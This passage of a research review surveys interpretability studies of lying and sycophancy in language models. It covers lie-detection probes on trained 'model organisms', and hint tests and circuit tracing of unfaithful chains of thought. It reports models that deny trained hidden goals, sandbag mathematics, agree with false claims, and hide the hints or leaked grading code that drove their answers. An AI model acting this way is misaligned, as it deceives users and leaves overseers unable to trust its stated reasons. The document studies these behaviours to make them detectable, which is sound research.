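| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Underperforms on mathematics in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |
| Median | 0.91 | 0.91 | 40% | 39% |

The self-report score does not require a probe. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to "No" (admitting a lie) and "Yes" (denying one) when asked whether it responded truthfully. A lying model may still answer "Yes", but the score can detect the lie if "No" is slightly more likely than it would be after an honest denial. On these organisms, the score did about as well as the probe overall, and much better on the two that make assumptions about gender. This test therefore gives little reason to prefer the probe, but it does suggest that the relevant information affects the probabilities of the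 model's next words.

### Why an earlier test came out worse

Cooney and colleagues found that probes performed poorly on their organisms. They reported balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe of Goldowsky-Dill's design scored a median of 0.85 when prompts told models to lie, but only 0.52 on the organisms. Cooney and colleagues also trained their own probe, which reads the activations at the model's answer to the question "did you lie?" Its score fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only cases in which the chain of thought revealed the belief.

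The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, and Cooney and colleagues set theirs using answers to ordinary requests. Both of their probes scored 0.75 on AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. The thresholds in the table above come from each organism's own honest denials, which an investigator would have to collect before examining an unfamiliar model.

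The elaborate probe design probably explains little of the remaining gap between 0.75 and 0.91, because a much simpler set of linear probes from the same study had a median of 0.90. The larger and more varied training data is a likelier explanation, perhaps together with the method of comparing "Yes." and "No."

Researchers trained all these model organisms to lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) suggests that spontaneous lies may be harder to detect. Its detectors separated truthful responses from instructed deception with AUROCs between 0.90 and 1.00, but from spontaneous deception with AUROCs between only 0.53 and 0.72. The results on political questions are more encouraging, though a model that has learned to give false answers on certain topics is not quite lying spontaneously either.

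### Two misses that may be correct

A probe for knowing falsehoods should not flag a model's sincere denial of a goal, even if an observer knows that training gave the model that goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this explains two of their probe's apparent failures.

The Bird Labs model promotes the company only when a line in its prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer. It did so in 158 of 159 answers to enterprise customers' questions about GPUs, and in none of 159 answers to free users. It denies having this goal to both groups. At the 2% threshold, the probe flagged 94% of its denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona with free users, one that "believes" it has no hidden goal.

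This seems plausible, since the model behaves toward free users as the original model would. It also makes the other results more convincing, because the probe's reading changes with whether the goal is active even though the model, the topic and the denial stay the same. The probe still partly separated responses to free users from honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75, so its reading may not depend only on whether the goal is active. The result is a problem for anyone who wants to use such a probe to clear a model before release, because the probe can miss a goal when the persona that has it is absent from the test.

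The argument is weaker for the model that underperforms on mathematics in English. The probe caught only 5% of its lies, and an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, caught only 6%. When Hollinsworth and colleagues put an example of the model's own underperformance earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They take this as evidence that, without the example, the model did not necessarily believe it had the goal.

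However, they had kept only the denials that a monitor reading the chain of thought had flagged as lies. The model's reasoning included the statement that it was trained to underperform on mathematics questions in English, so it had the information in some form. Adding the example also makes the denial conflict with behaviour visible in the conversation, so the denial more closely resembles the falsehoods in the probe's training data. The probe may have improved because of this resemblance rather than because the model acquired a belief.

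Some independent evidence supports their reading. When Cooney and colleagues gave these model organisms new mathematics questions, the models reasoned about underperforming 94% of the time. The knowledge might become active when the model does mathematics and stay mostly inactive when someone asks about its goals. But researchers need this kind of evidence, gathered without the probe, before they can excuse a missed lie. Otherwise they could explain away any miss by saying that the model didn't believe it was lying.

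### How often an alarm is right

Even the best probe in the table would produce mostly false alarms if lies were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 denials are lies, and the probe catches 94% of lies with a 2% false-positive rate. It would flag 94 lies and 198 honest denials.

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 100 | 94 |
| Honest denials | 9,900 | 198 |
| Total | 10,000 | 292 |

Only 94 of the 292 alarms, or about 32%, are right. A probe with the median catch rate of 40% would raise 40 true alarms and the same 198 false ones, so about 17% of its alarms would be right. If 1 denial in 10 were a lie, about 84% of the better probe's alarms would be right.

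An alarm still raises the chance that a given denial is a lie from 1% to 32%. That might justify a closer look at the model, but it would not justify a firm conclusion about what the model believed. Repeating the question may not help much, because whatever caused a false alarm the first time could easily cause another.

### Does each kind of deception need its own probe?

Natarajan and colleagues think researchers should stop looking for a universal deception probe. They started with Goldowsky-Dill's method and replaced the generic honest and deceptive prompts with pairs written for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing or dishonesty under pressure. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets, using Gemma-2-9B. The original prompts gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The single prompt pair that did best on a validation set raised this to 0.721, and choosing the best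 specialised pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The largest gain was on questions where a model contradicts a known fact under pressure. The original probe scored 0.374 on these, which is worse than chance, while a probe trained with prompts about pressure scored 0.697.

The 0.797 figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing every probe's results. With more than twenty specialised pairs to choose from, some would do well by luck. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the figure is an upper limit, but in experiments on synthetic data, the matched probes often beat the original even when chosen in advance.

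The results show that a probe trained on one kind of deception can miss another. They are weaker evidence that no single probe could detect every kind, because each of these probes was trained on only one pair of instructions. The probes in the FIBS study, trained on 28 families of data, worked on several kinds of falsehood. Ying and colleagues also found that broader training recovered a more general truth direction.

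Natarajan and colleagues say their probes capture deceptive intent. If so, we might learn something about why a model told a lie from which probe detects it best. But the training labels again record only which instruction the model received. A probe trained with prompts about pressure might respond to signs of pressure in the conversation even if the pressure was not why the model lied.

### What an alarm rules out in the Sydney case

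If a reliable probe flags the model's statement that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model didn't make the statement out of ignorance. This rules out the first explanation for agreement in the Sydney table. If the reading comes from the conversation itself, it is also evidence against the user having persuaded the model.

A lie-detection probe would raise the same alarm whether the model was seeking the user's approval, following an instruction to play a confused tourist, or trying to misinform the user for some further purpose. The model might also have stated the falsehood by reflex, if training had taught it to agree with users and the truth signal had no influence on what it said. Only the attempt to misinform the user would be strategic deception, and a researcher would have to test for that aim to identify it.

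We learn even less from this kind of probe when the model corrects the user. The model believes what it says whether it is aiming at the truth or at a good grade, so the probe should not detect a lie.

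## Why a model agrees with a user's false claim

When a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a lie-detection probe leaves several explanations open. Sycophantic agreement is the best-studied case in which researchers try to choose among them. They can keep the false claim fixed while changing who makes it, who will read the answer, or which parts of the model are working. The main dispute is whether the model is seeking the user's approval or giving the user's word too much weight as evidence.

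### Attention heads that respond to errors

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) asked whether a model that agrees with a false claim has missed the error or registered it and agreed anyway. The single-author preprint covers twelve models with publicly available weights. In one task, a user gave a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asked, "Am I correct?" In another, the model labelled statements about different facts as true or false. Pandey measured how much each attention head's output differed, on average, between right and wrong answers.

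Mostly the same attention heads responded most strongly in both tasks. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, and 13 of the top 15 for one task were also in the top 15 for the other. Random selection would produce an overlap of about one head. Across the twelve models, the shared proportion ranged from 40% to 87%.

Pandey then set the outputs of the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero. The model's rate of agreement with users' false claims rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at labelling statements true or false only moved from 69% to 70%. Zeroing other heads with output weights of the same size shifted the model's log-odds toward agreement by 0.6, compared with 3.9 for the shared heads.

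Pandey mainly studies why models agree with false claims, but this experiment may be better evidence of why they correct them. Gemma-2-2B declined to agree with 72 of every 100 false claims when intact, and with only 19 when the heads were silenced. So at least 53 of those 72 refusals depended on the heads. The Minerva experiment lacked this kind of test. If the heads carry the information that the claim is false, that information is part of the reason the model corrects people.

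The same result could also arise if the heads merely favoured the word "No". When Pandey translated the shared direction into words, one end favoured "neither" and "none" and the other favoured "yup" and "agreed". But if the heads generally pushed the model toward negative answers, disabling them should also have affected its accuracy on the true-or-false task, which hardly changed. This also means that the model did not need these heads to judge a statement. They seem instead to carry its knowledge into its reply to a user.

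### Limits of the override account

Pandey concludes that the models register the error and agree anyway. However, Gemma-2-2B mislabelled 31% of statements in the true-or-false task and agreed with 28% of users' false claims, so it may have agreed with some of those claims because it failed to register the error.

Qwen3-8B agreed with every false claim in the test, yet 25 of its top 34 heads were the same in both tasks. A probe trained to tell whether the user was right also separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.85. Since the model always agreed with the false claims, the probe is unlikely to have relied on signs that the model was about to say "No". But silencing the shared heads lowered agreement by 61 percentage points. These heads apparently help Qwen3-8B agree with the user, while the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B help it correct the user, so we can't assume that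 a head that responds to an error helps the model correct it.

The test of necessity failed in the largest models. Pandey replaced the outputs of 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B with their average values, and agreement rose by only 3.5 points, which was within the noise. The proposed explanation is that other heads among the model's 5,120 may supply the same information. That could well be right, but the result would look the same if the 57 heads did little. Removing the direction that separates wrong from right user claims had a clearer effect, raising agreement by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B and by 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B. In Gemma-2-27B, it raised agreement from 10.5% to 100%, so the model may have lost the ability to disagree at all.

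Meta built the two Llama models on the same base weights and changed only the later training. The older model agreed with 39% of false claims and the newer one with 3.5%, but the shared heads still made up 57 of the top 72 in the older model and 51 in the newer. Pandey found something similar after training Mistral-7B to prefer corrections. Its agreement fell from 28% to 2%, while a probe trained on the user's errors worked about as well on plain true and false statements as it had before. In Davidson's terms, the training seems to have left the belief half of the pair in place and changed what the model did with it.

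Pandey's vocabulary can mislead. "Lying" in the preprint means a difference in activations between true and false assertions, and Pandey disclaims any conclusion about knowledge or intent. Much of the "lying" data comes from labelling statements, a task in which the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. The phrase "agrees anyway" also doesn't explain why the model agrees. It could override an error signal to please the user, or because it gives the user's claim more weight than its own memory.

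### The user's word as evidence

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) proposes that sycophantic agreement comes from misplaced trust. A model should change its answer when a prompt supplies good new information. On this view, sycophancy is the same process going wrong, because the model gives an unsupported assertion more weight than it deserves.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether models agree with false claims only to please the user. They took multiple-choice questions that four commercial models (Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6) had answered correctly, and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. They attributed the endorsement to the user, a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several experts who agreed, or a lookup tool that the model itself had called. The credible sources changed the models' answers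 far more often than the user did, whereas the user should have had the most influence if the models were only trying to please them. The user did have more influence than the friend, so the speaker's identity mattered somewhat.

The models also followed an independent source more often when the prompt gave it a higher accuracy rate (20%, 50% or 90%). When the user reported a lookup tool's result, most models shifted their answers nearly as much as when the tool returned the result directly.

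A user who cites a professor may be hinting that she agrees, in which case siding with the professor would please her too. Shapira and colleagues separated the two influences by having the user and the professor endorse different wrong answers in the same prompt. When models changed their answers, they chose the professor's answer more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models agree mainly to win the user's approval, at least for these models on factual questions.

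### When the user cannot see the answer

A model might agree with a user's false claim only when the user will read the answer. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer and might reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted answers toward the wrong option by similar amounts in both conditions.

A model that ignored these instructions would give the same null result. To check for this, the experimenters asked the models who would receive the response. They also added a side decision in which one option earned points only if the response reached the user, so the best choice depended on the audience.

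The experiment shows that a model can defer with no user to please, but approval may still contribute to deference in ordinary conversation. Both conditions removed the incentive to seek approval, because the prompt stated that only factual correctness would count and that the user's approval would never affect the score, the model's training or its reward. To find out what approval contributes, researchers could add a condition in which the user's rating decides the score. A habit of agreeing that the model acquired because agreement once earned approval would also persist when the audience changed.

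### What else goes when sycophancy goes

If deference to users is part of a general process of updating, reducing it should make models less responsive to good evidence. The four commercial models fit this pattern. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% of the time when it came from a credible source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. On half of the questions in this comparison, the model had first answered wrongly and the source endorsed the right answer, so Opus 5 also rejected corrections it should have accepted. A low rate of sycophancy can therefore reflect a general resistance to changing answers.

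Shapira and colleagues then looked for a shared mechanism in two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 examples per model of giving way to a user. If ℓ is the model's loss on such a response, which is higher when the response is less likely, then setting a single weight *w* to zero changes the loss by roughly

−*w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w*

A large positive score means that setting the weight to zero should make the sycophantic response less likely. The researchers excluded the weights that mattered most for giving plain factual answers and following general instructions. They then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, out of billions in each model.

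On new questions, the rate at which Llama gave way to the user fell from 57.4% to 37.5%, and Qwen's rate fell from 51.3% to 29.4%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. The models mostly kept their general abilities. They also mostly kept the ability to learn the meanings of made-up labels from examples in the prompt, which suggests that they could still use their context.

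But they had also become less responsive to reliable sources, even though the weights were chosen without any examples involving them. The next table shows how much a claim changed the log-odds of the answer it supported.

| Who endorses what | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source, a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
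| Reliable source, the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, the influence of a user's false claim fell by 35%, as intended, but the influence of a reliable correction also fell, by 53%. The results were better in Qwen, where the falls were 42% and 25%, respectively.

As a further check, the researchers selected a new set of 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources. This set shared 39% of its weights with the sycophancy set in Llama and 30% in Qwen. For comparison, repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples gave overlaps of 85% and 70%, and a selection based on recalling facts gave about 1%. The two behaviours therefore share many of the same weights, but not all.

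### Giving way to a wish

One part of these results doesn't fit the updating account well. To test whether the pruning worked on new kinds of influence, Shapira and colleagues included prompts in which the user expresses a wish, such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by a wrong option. A wish gives almost no evidence about which answer is correct, so a model that only weighed evidence should have ignored it.

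The table shows the percentage of correct answers that each model abandoned. The "warned" columns show the results when a system prompt told the model to avoid being overly agreeable and to consider whether the user's claim was correct.

| What the user offers | Llama | Llama, warned | Qwen | Qwen, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unsupported belief or doubt | 57.4 | 21.8 | 51.3 | 48.3 |
| A wish | 57.7 | 4.3 | 73.6 | 41.8 |
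| An argument | 89.7 | 79.2 | 72.1 | 70.1 |

Llama deferred to wishes as often as to beliefs, and Qwen deferred to wishes considerably more often. The warning nearly eliminated Llama's deference to wishes but barely reduced its deference to arguments. This is roughly what one would expect if Llama was accommodating the user's wishes but being persuaded by the arguments. Qwen showed the same contrast less sharply.

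Models may agree with a user's wish for reasons other than seeking approval. Some of the prompts were close to requests, such as "Please let it be" followed by the option, so the models may have read them as instructions. They may also favor whichever option the prompt singles out. Removing the 1,000 weights also reduced deference to wishes, to 38.7% in Llama and 36.0% in Qwen, so these shared weights don't seem to respond only to evidence. The figures come from two small models and may not carry over to the commercial ones, but they make it hard to attribute all factual sycophancy to misplaced trust.

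### How an opinion reaches the answer

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces a user's opinion through three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Chen, Ying and colleagues point out that earlier studies of attention heads, including Pandey's, rarely separate heads that carry the user's opinion from heads that output an answer. Both kinds of head would behave differently depending on whether the model agrees with the user.

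To isolate the effect of the user's opinion, Chen and colleagues used three versions of each multiple-choice question. The first included no opinion, and the model answered correctly, say with D. The second added the user's belief that the answer was B, and the model switched to B. The third included no opinion but swapped the labels B and D, so that B was correct. The model answered B in both the second and third versions, but the user's opinion caused that answer only in the second.

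They copied activations at the last token from the plain version into each altered version, one layer at a time, and checked whether the answer moved back toward D. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, copying had almost no effect on the relabelled version until layer 17, where the model starts to retrieve its answer, but it began to affect the version with an opinion around layer 12. The opinion had therefore reached the last token several layers before the model started to retrieve its answer.

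A small set of early attention heads carried the user's opinion. Probes could read the user's wrong answer from these heads' outputs but mostly failed to read the correct answer. Switching off a few of these heads in Llama removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely reduced accuracy on plain questions, though in the other two models more heads carried the opinion. Largely the same heads were involved in free-form trivia, where the answers aren't labeled with letters. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the model's original answer.

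This makes it less likely that the model first settles on Canberra and a later step replaces it with Sydney, as one version of the override account holds. In these experiments, the user's opinion biases the retrieval itself. The wrong answer's probability rises at the depth where the correct answer's would otherwise have risen. An error signal might still exist in a form this measurement misses, because Chen and colleagues tracked only answers that were ready for output.

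The opinion heads and Pandey's shared heads have opposite effects, at least in some models. Silencing the opinion heads makes Llama-3.1-8B agree with the user less, whereas silencing the shared heads makes Gemma-2-2B agree more. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the shared heads reduced agreement, so that set may include heads that carry the opinion, but nobody has checked.

### Whether the accounts conflict

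An error signal and an over-trusted user can easily coexist. Suppose a model's tendency to agree is

*t* + *a* − *e*

where *e* is the strength of its own evidence against the claim, *t* is the weight it gives to the user's testimony, and *a* is the weight it gives to pleasing her. It agrees when the total is positive. For the Sydney claim, let *e* be 3, *t* be 4 and *a* be 0. The total is 1, so the model agrees, even though it registers the claim as false and has no interest in approval. Setting *e* to zero makes agreement more likely, as Pandey found in Gemma-2-2B, and reducing *t* makes it less likely, as Chen and colleagues found with the opinion heads.

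This model trusts the user too much in the sense that it gives her claim too much weight as evidence. If *e* and *t* are read as log-odds, an *e* of 3 means that the model's own evidence puts the odds at about 20 to 1 against Sydney. If users are three times as likely to name Sydney when it is the capital as when it isn't, her claim should lower those odds to about 7 to 1 against, and the model should still correct her. A *t* of 4 means that the model treats her claim as though users were 55 times as likely to name Sydney when it is the capital as when it isn't.

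Now let *t* be 1 and *a* be 3. The total is again 1, and silencing the error signal has the same effect. Pandey's experiment therefore can't distinguish an approval-seeking model from a gullible one. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to change something that affects only *t* or only *a*.

| Change | If the model seeks approval | If it over-trusts testimony | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credible source makes the claim instead of the user | Less agreement | More agreement | More agreement |
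| The user cannot see the answer | Less agreement | No change | Little change, though approval earned nothing either way |
| The user states only a wish | Agreement | No agreement | Frequent agreement, in two small models |
| The experimenter silences the error signal | More agreement | More agreement | More in Gemma-2-2B, less in Qwen3-8B |

I think the top row is the strongest evidence in the table, and it favours testimony. The evidence about wishes points the other way. I conclude that both weights are above zero and that their proportions vary between models and prompts.

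It is still disputed whether the user's claim changes the model's overall judgment or only its answer. The model may have updated and now lean toward Sydney, or it may have been overruled and still lean toward Canberra. Finding an error signal doesn't settle this, since *e* is part of the sum in both cases. A researcher could ask, in the same conversation, a question whose answer depends on the capital, such as which city's airport a visitor to the national parliament should fly to. A model that had updated would presumably say Sydney's. One that was only being agreeable might say Canberra's, though it might also say Sydney's to keep agreeing with the user.

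### Reading the motive from the activations

If a model can agree for several reasons, its activations might differ depending on the reason. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, looked for three modes of sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B: agreeing out of warmth, to win approval, and to avoid conflict. They wrote 948 situations involving social pressure and ran each one with a system prompt for each mode, and once with a neutral prompt.

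A language model judging from the text alone identified the condition correctly 57.8% of the time, while linear probes on the activations separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onward. The text did reveal some differences, since guessing among the judge's five labels would have scored 20%. The judge recognised approval-seeking 72% of the time but conflict-avoidance only 19% of the time, so most of the difference that the text doesn't show is in conflict-avoidance.

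As with the early deception probes, these probes may have detected only which prompt the model received, not three motives. Jain and colleagues tried to exclude this by removing the personas and using only the situation to create pressure. Probes still separated the modes with 96.7% accuracy. But a situation that invites flattery differs in content from one that threatens a quarrel, and the researchers say that the separation may reflect regularities in the text of the situations instead of genuine motivational states.

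Adding eight directions associated with approval-seeking to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the approval-seeking mode's effect on the output. The same procedure reproduced 40% of the effect for conflict-avoidance. Removing such directions from a run already in the corresponding mode barely changed the output. So the directions can produce the behaviour, but the model doesn't depend on them for it.

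Jain and colleagues also report that the neutral prompt's activations were closest to the conflict-avoidant mode 85% of the time. They take this as a sign that the model avoids conflict by default rather than seeking approval. A more mundane explanation is that the conflict-avoidant prompt changes the activations least, which is consistent with its effect on the replies also being the hardest to recognise.

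### Facts and opinions

A matter of taste has no error to detect, so agreeing with a user about one can't involve overriding an error signal, as agreeing with a false claim can. Pandey found that agreement with contested opinions used many of the same attention heads as agreement with false claims, but the heads wrote nearly perpendicular directions in the two cases.

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, found that models differ in why they agree with a user's false claim. They studied conversations in which the user pushed back after the assistant had either corrected a false claim or stayed neutral on an opinion. They trained a probe to detect when the assistant gave in during one kind of conversation, then tested it on the other kind.

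| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Measured by AUROC, capitulation on facts and capitulation on opinions look much alike in Gemma and fairly distinct in Llama. Steering showed the same pattern. In Llama, a direction built from opinion examples changed the rate of capitulation on opinions by 59 percentage points, but a direction built from factual examples changed it by only 19. In Gemma, both directions worked about equally well on both kinds.

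Baez and colleagues recorded activations at the end of the model's reply, after it had given in to the user or held firm, so the probes may partly be detecting the wording of the reply. This problem affects the steering results less. For the Sydney case, those results mean that we may learn little about why a model agrees with a user's claim about geography by studying why it agrees with her politics, and that a result from one model may not hold in another. Sycophantic praise also seems to have separate causes, since removing the weights that supported factual sycophancy had no consistent effect on how warmly the models praised users' poems and arguments.

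### The rows that remain

The Sydney table lists four explanations for agreement. Researchers can rule out ignorance by using only questions that the model answers correctly when nobody has offered an opinion, as Shapira and Chen both did. Excess trust in testimony has the best support, especially in the commercial models. Approval-seeking is possible wherever the user's reaction could matter, and the responses to wishes are some evidence for it in smaller models. The model may also be following an instruction or a role, since a wish can sound like a request and Jain's modes began as system prompts.

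The evidence from Gemma-2-2B counts against the explanation that a trained habit produces corrections and the error signal has no effect on them. The model could still be correcting the user because the claim is false or because it expects a grade, since both explanations depend on the error signal.

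## When a model states its own reasons

Suppose a user names Sydney as Australia's capital and a model corrects them. An error signal can't show whether the model is aiming at the truth or at a good grade, but the model's own words might. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, which could include "the user is mistaken, so I should say so" or "this looks like a graded question". But the model generates these remarks in the same way as the rest of its text, so they may be plausible stories about its reasons rather than reports of them.

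### Hints that go unmentioned

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, some of them preceded by worked examples. When they reordered the options so that the right answer in every example was (A), the models chose (A) more often on new questions and became less accurate. A user's suggestion of a wrong answer had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by as much as 36%. The models' explanations almost never mentioned either influence and gave other reasons for the wrong answer.

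In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models. They asked each question with and without a hint that pointed to an option the model had not chosen. They used six kinds of hint, including the user's opinion, a black square beside the right option in earlier examples, and leaked code from a grader. When the model switched to the hinted option, they checked its chain of thought for a statement that it had used the hint.

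Some switches happen by chance, so the researchers corrected for them. Suppose each question has four options, and out of 100 answers, 30 switch to the hinted option and 5 switch to each of the other two. About 5 of the 30 would probably have switched anyway, which leaves about 25 that the hint caused. If the model acknowledges the hint in 10 of the 30, the corrected rate is 10 out of 25, or 40%. On this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

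Models can also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) compared answers to reversed questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered "Yes" to both and gave a coherent argument each time, which suggests a bias toward "Yes" that the models did not mention in either argument.

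### Newer models

Anthropic has said in documents released with its recent models that these models no longer use hints often enough for this test to work. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes this. For that project, an automated system at Redwood Research, working under human direction, repeated the test on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 series, and all of them still followed some hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly ignored a user's wrong opinion, but it followed a misleading black square on 24% of eligible questions and followed leaked grading code more often than that.

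All thirty models acknowledged a hint more often when it led them to a wrong answer than when it led them to the right one, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap is an artefact, because a model may solve a question on its second attempt without needing the hint. Excluding questions that a model ever answered correctly unaided reduced the gap to 19 points. Cornish and Rogers (2025) found a similar difference in DeepSeek R1, which acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This may be because a model pointed to the right answer can usually find a good argument for it, whereas a wrong answer may have little in its favour except the hint.

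The overall rates are much less certain. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. It also found that two ways of judging the same responses gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. The Redwood project couldn't reproduce Anthropic's R1 results either, and found that an older judge model gave much lower rates than a newer one. For many recent models, researchers can see only a summary of the chain of thought. So we can't yet tell whether models have become more likely to acknowledge hints.

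A model's final answer may reveal even less about its reasons than its chain of thought does. *Lie to Me* used a keyword search and found that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its final answers. Keyword searches are crude, but the difference is very large.

### What an omission shows

A model that doesn't mention a hint may still have given its operative reason. A black square might make one option seem more plausible, much as the item on the right may have looked better to the people in Alvarez's example. The square would then be an explanatory reason, and the model could still have acted on the considerations it wrote down. This is harder to believe about leaked grading code, which directly shows which answer will be marked correct.

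*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes restarting the model from different points in its reasoning to find out where a hint acts. For example, an experimenter could keep the written argument, delete the hint, and let the model finish. If the model still gives the hinted answer, the hint is influencing the answer through the argument. If it returns to its original answer, the hint was probably acting separately from the argument.

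Probes offer some evidence that models often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) conclude this from probes and steering in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) found that probes applied before the chain of thought could predict when a model would rationalise a hinted answer, though such probes may be detecting only that the model will follow the hint. Settling on an answer early also doesn't make the stated reasons false. A person who knows at once that Canberra is the capital of Australia can still give her real grounds for thinking so.

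### Working backward to a suggested answer

In Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a case in which a model reasoned in the opposite direction from its written explanation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply cos(23423) by 5 and round down, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate this cosine directly, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4, so the answer was 4.

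To see where the 0.8 came from, they used circuit tracing. This method replaces parts of the model with a network of more interpretable features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, and estimates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The trace ran as follows:

1. The model picked up the 4 from the user's message.
2. It picked up from the problem that the next step would be to multiply by 5.
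3. It combined these to get 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8.
4. It wrote 0.8 as the value of the cosine, then did the multiplication and arrived at 4.

The cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians and about 0.921 if it is in degrees, so 0.8 is wrong either way. Any cosine from 0.8 up to just below 1 would have given the user's answer after rounding down, so the choice of exactly 0.8 also fits the model having divided that answer by 5. Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the features at each step in the original model, which disrupted the later steps and stopped the model from working backward. The model also worked backward from other suggested answers.

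The researchers traced two other calculations for comparison. When the problem used the square root of 0.64 instead, the trace matched the model's written working. When the problem used the cosine but the user suggested no answer, the model claimed to have used a calculator, but the trace showed no sign of a real calculation. Circuit tracing can therefore support a model's explanation as well as contradict it.

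This comes closer than a truth probe to being evidence of an operative reason. A probe might show that the model represents "the cosine is 0.8" as false, but the model could have had many reasons for writing it. The trace identifies the consideration that produced the number, which is that the user got 4, and shows the model choosing an intermediate value that leads to 4. The output also depends on the consideration's content, since a different suggested answer produces a different cosine. An accidental effect, like the loosening of the climber's grip, would be unlikely to vary with that content in this way.

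The trace doesn't show why the model tries to match the user's answer. The model might be seeking approval or might trust the user's arithmetic, and both would produce the same division by 5. The trace also doesn't show whether the model represents its written working as misleading. The method doesn't explain why attention heads focus on particular tokens, its replacement network only approximates the original, and the researchers say they got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

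### Reasons a model can put into words

A model can report a consideration accurately only if the information is in a form it can put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which Davide and Collovà used on Minerva-7B. For each word in the vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in activation space that tends to make the model say that word, immediately or later. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few such directions the "J-space", which accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations.

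The J-space also affects reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. When the experimenters swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. Similar swaps redirected the answer on 70% of 50 such prompts.

But some processing doesn't depend on the J-space. In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the experimenters swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French".

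| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

If someone had asked the altered model what language it was writing in, it would presumably have said French while continuing to write in Spanish. Its answer would have been wrong because the model used a different representation to identify the language than it used to write.

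Even a correct report may not describe what produced the behaviour. The model can break lines of text at a consistent width without any count of characters appearing in the J-space. When the model is asked for the count, the number appears there and the model answers correctly. Altering that number changes the answer but not where the model breaks lines.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore caution that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the J-space. In the Sydney case, a trained habit of correcting people could do so. The lens might find no words about grades or approval because those considerations are absent, because they influence the answer without being reportable, or because they don't correspond to a single token, as the basic lens requires.

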